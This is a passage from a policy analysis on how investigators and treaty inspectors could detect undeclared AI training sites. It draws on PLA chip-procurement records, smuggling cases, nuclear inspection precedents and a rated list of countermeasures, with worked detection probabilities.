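Investigators without an informant can look for evidence of the purchase. Costello (2026) did this for the research firm WireScreen in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, using more than 3,800 procurement records from the Chinese government and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military.

Costello found that restricted Nvidia chips kept appearing in the military's records after each round of US controls. They included the A100 and H100, as well as the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Many procurement notices named the Nvidia product, and the military published them through its own official channels. The buyers included operational units, cyber-warfare organisations and defence institutions on the US trade blacklist.

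He also traced a network of 374 companies and institutions involved in the purchases. Over time, military buyers relied more on intermediaries, shell companies and firms that rent out computing power. The records often described server systems containing American chips as "domestic", so an analyst who searched only for Nvidia's name would have missed some of them.

A procurement notice shows that a buyer wanted or ordered a chip. To confirm delivery, an investigator also needs evidence such as a customs entry, an invoice or a serial number. WireScreen, for example, could not confirm shipments by the reseller Foshan Runli. A notice also doesn't establish which building the chips went to or whether anyone used them for training. The C4ADS shipment records are closer to proof of delivery because they describe goods that crossed a border.

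The military's purchases could be traced because it published tenders for them, which a private actor setting up a hidden site has no reason to do. The study is therefore most useful for finding such a site through its suppliers. Investigators could check whether any of the companies Costello identified had also delivered equipment to an address with a large new power supply.

Rahman argues that banks and tax offices, which hold records that aren't public, could easily detect a private company in a market economy spending hundreds of millions of dollars on AI hardware. He compares this to how financial authorities catch people who split payments to stay below a reporting limit.

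The smuggling cases suggest this is too optimistic. The sellers in the Operation Gatekeeper and Super Micro cases knew about purchases of $160 million and $2.5 billion, but they allegedly had false information about where the chips would end up. Total spending is therefore less informative than a mismatch between the purchase and the buyer. For example, a bank could ask why a small property firm in Tampa was buying hundreds of AI chips.

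A purchase of 16 H100s for $500,000 wouldn't stand out in most companies' accounts. The middle site's $60 million of chips would stand out at a small firm but not at a large cloud company. Almost any buyer would struggle to explain the largest site's $3 billion of chips as a routine purchase.

Financial investigations are also slow. The Megaspeed investigation began in 2024 and was still open in November 2026, with the Justice Department now leading it, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. In two years, the middle site could complete seven consecutive 100-day training runs.

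### When to inspect a building

A challenge inspection needs an address and a good enough reason to enter. A domestic investigator would usually have to persuade a judge. States in a treaty would have to agree in advance on what evidence was sufficient, and no such standard exists for AI. A steady power load shouldn't be enough by itself, because that standard would also justify inspecting cold stores. A sensible minimum might be two pieces of evidence from unrelated sources, such as an installer's report and an invoice for servers.

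The hypothetical search of 20,000 buildings shows how much a second source helps. It flagged about 205 buildings, of which 4.5 on average were hidden AI sites, so the odds for any flagged building were 4.5 to 200, a chance of about 2%. Suppose a specific, detailed tip is 20 times as common for a hidden site as for an ordinary building. If someone has reported a flagged building, its odds become 90 to 200, a chance of about 31%. If investigators also find a suspicious purchase linked to the same address, and such purchases are ten times as common for hidden sites, the chance rises to 82%. This assumes that the purchase record and the tip are independent, which they wouldn't be if the informant had based the tip on the invoice.

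A treaty may allow only a few visits. As a precedent, Rahman cites the short-notice inspections that the United States and Russia agreed to allow at each other's nuclear facilities, 18 a year from 2011 to 2022. If inspectors visited 18 of the 205 buildings at random, they would find 0.4 hidden sites on average.

Network monitoring could direct those visits. In the earlier example, a mediocre traffic test cut the 205 buildings to about 12. Inspectors could visit all 12 and would find about two hidden sites instead of 0.4. They could use the other six visits on buildings that the traffic test had dropped but other evidence pointed to.

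Network evidence can also raise or confirm suspicion about a particular address. An internet scan like Lava's may identify the address, and a carrier's records may support an informant's claim that two warehouses are being used together.

### What inspectors could establish on site

Finding AI chips in an undeclared building would show that the site was unregistered. Inspectors would need more evidence to show that someone had diverted the chips or used them to train a forbidden model.

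| Question | Evidence in the building | What could remain unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does it hold undeclared AI chips? | The chips, counted and switched on | Whether the operator removed others before the visit |
| Did someone divert them? | Identifiers that lead to the last declared owner | Who handled the chips after that owner |
| Were they training a model? | Activity logs, training data, stored weights, a job still running | What ran earlier, if the operator deleted the logs |
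| Did the run break a compute limit? | Chip count, logs and the date the power load began | The exact total, and any work done at other sites |
| Who else took part? | Staff, contracts, invoices, internet addresses | People who dealt only with an intermediary |

Interviews can fill some of the gaps, and Baker and colleagues count them as a separate layer of verification. An inspector can question an engineer and a manager separately and compare their accounts of when the machines arrived and what they ran. Baker and colleagues warn that interviews depend on whether people can lie without being caught. Better lie-detection technology might help, but governments could abuse it.

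An inspector who finds an empty hall may still find that the building has far more power and cooling than its tenant's business needs, and the electricity company's records will show when the load stopped. But the inspector cannot prove that no copy of the model's weights exists elsewhere.

Rahman notes that when training is spread over several buildings, a visit to one can produce evidence that exposes the others. But some training methods keep working after losing a site, so the run could continue while inspectors studied the evidence. He recommends inspecting all the suspected sites in a coordinated operation.

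### How undeclared nuclear sites came to light

The nearest precedent for finding secret facilities is nuclear non-proliferation. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how inspectors check that states are not secretly making nuclear weapons. All but ten states have promised not to acquire them. Those that promised must declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material, and international inspectors regularly check the declared facilities.

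To find secret facilities, the inspectors depend mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies, which have spies and satellites. The inspectors combine these tips with their own limited information to identify a suspected site, then investigate it. The agencies share tips voluntarily, so an agency could hold one back to protect its source.

Nuclear inspectors used to concentrate on declared facilities, and they repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons while inspectors were visiting the country. That failure led governments to strengthen the inspection system, and newer agreements make it politically much easier to inspect a suspected site. An AI treaty that relied on a chip registry and visits to registered data centres would repeat the mistake of concentrating on declared sites.

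Baker reports that the stronger system has had no known major failures, but it has faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations. Catching three out of three would be weak evidence of a high detection rate, because a system that catches only half of all attempts would still do so one time in eight. The record would also omit any violation that nobody discovered.

The comparison between nuclear programmes and AI is weakest on time. Inspectors missed some secret nuclear facilities, but all the weapons programmes behind them ended or came to light before they produced a weapon. Nuclear programmes take years, so a detector could miss a facility at first and still find it in time. The middle site needs only 100 days. Nuclear work also leaves radioactive traces that inspectors can sample after the equipment has gone, while chips leave nothing similar. Many ordinary companies own AI chips,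 so a chip in an unexpected place is less suspicious than enriched uranium would be.

Baker is fairly optimistic about AI treaties, arguing that with enough preparation they would pose only difficulties that governments have already managed with nuclear weapons. But his argument covers training on large numbers of advanced chips that contain verification mechanisms, not older chips without them, which an actor could buy through informal channels. He also notes that states currently give AI security fairly low priority, so they may accept less intrusion than they did for nuclear weapons.

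The strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones, so he recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI and giving it legal powers that governments can expand quickly. This advice still applies to the search for hidden sites. The initial system could include a whistleblower programme and a right to request challenge inspections, because neither requires new chips.

### How Rahman ranks the options

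Rahman rated six ways of countering training that is spread over many small sites:

| Countermeasure | Against non-state actors | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Chip registry with location verification | High | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Registration by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
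| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring by internet carriers | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Rahman recommends the first four. Registering groups of chips by their memory would close a gap in the draft treaty, which counts only how fast a group can compute. He estimates that this would force an evader to run about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. The additional sites would also put more people in a position to report them.

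These ratings are his judgements, not measured detection rates, and he gives no numbers for "high" or "medium". They also assume that governments have put each measure in place, so the "high" ratings don't describe the current chance of catching anyone.

The rating for whistleblowing drops from high to low when a state runs the site, because a programme in one country can't easily reach or protect workers in another. The medium rating for inspections of state-run sites seems too high unless a treaty gives inspectors a right of entry, because a state hiding a site can otherwise refuse to let them in.

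### Combining the methods

Several weak methods can add up to a reasonably strong one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose that each year an unregistered site has a 30% chance of exposure by an informant, 20% by financial analysis, 20% by power records and satellite images, and 10% by network monitoring. These numbers are hypothetical. If the methods are independent, the site escapes only when all four miss it:

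**chance of detection = 1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9) = about 60%**

Network monitoring has a 10% chance of detection on its own, but it adds less than five percentage points here because the combined chance would already be 55% without it. It may contribute more by confirming a tip or a power record that would otherwise be too weak to justify an inspection.

A yearly figure overstates the chance of detecting a short run. If the same yearly chance were spread evenly over time, the site would have a 22% chance of exposure during a 100-day run and an 84% chance over two years. Rahman notes that this gives evaders a reason to finish quickly, although a faster run needs more chips and more money, which leave more traces.

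The calculation is wrong if a government protects the site. Police can then ignore the informant, and the government can refuse the inspection and order banks, electricity companies and carriers to keep quiet. The four methods use different records, but they are not independent in this case because the same government can block all of them.

If this protection cuts each method's chance of detection to a tenth of its normal value, the combined chance falls from 60% to about 8%. If a quarter of hidden sites had such protection, the average would be about 47%, but that figure would obscure the large gap between protected and unprotected sites.

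Detecting a protected site requires sources outside the government's control, such as foreign satellites and spies, a supplier in another country, or an engineer who has moved abroad. If one such source had a 20% chance of exposing the site each year, it would raise the combined chance of exposure from 8% to 26%. For an unprotected site, the same source would raise the chance only from 60% to 68%.
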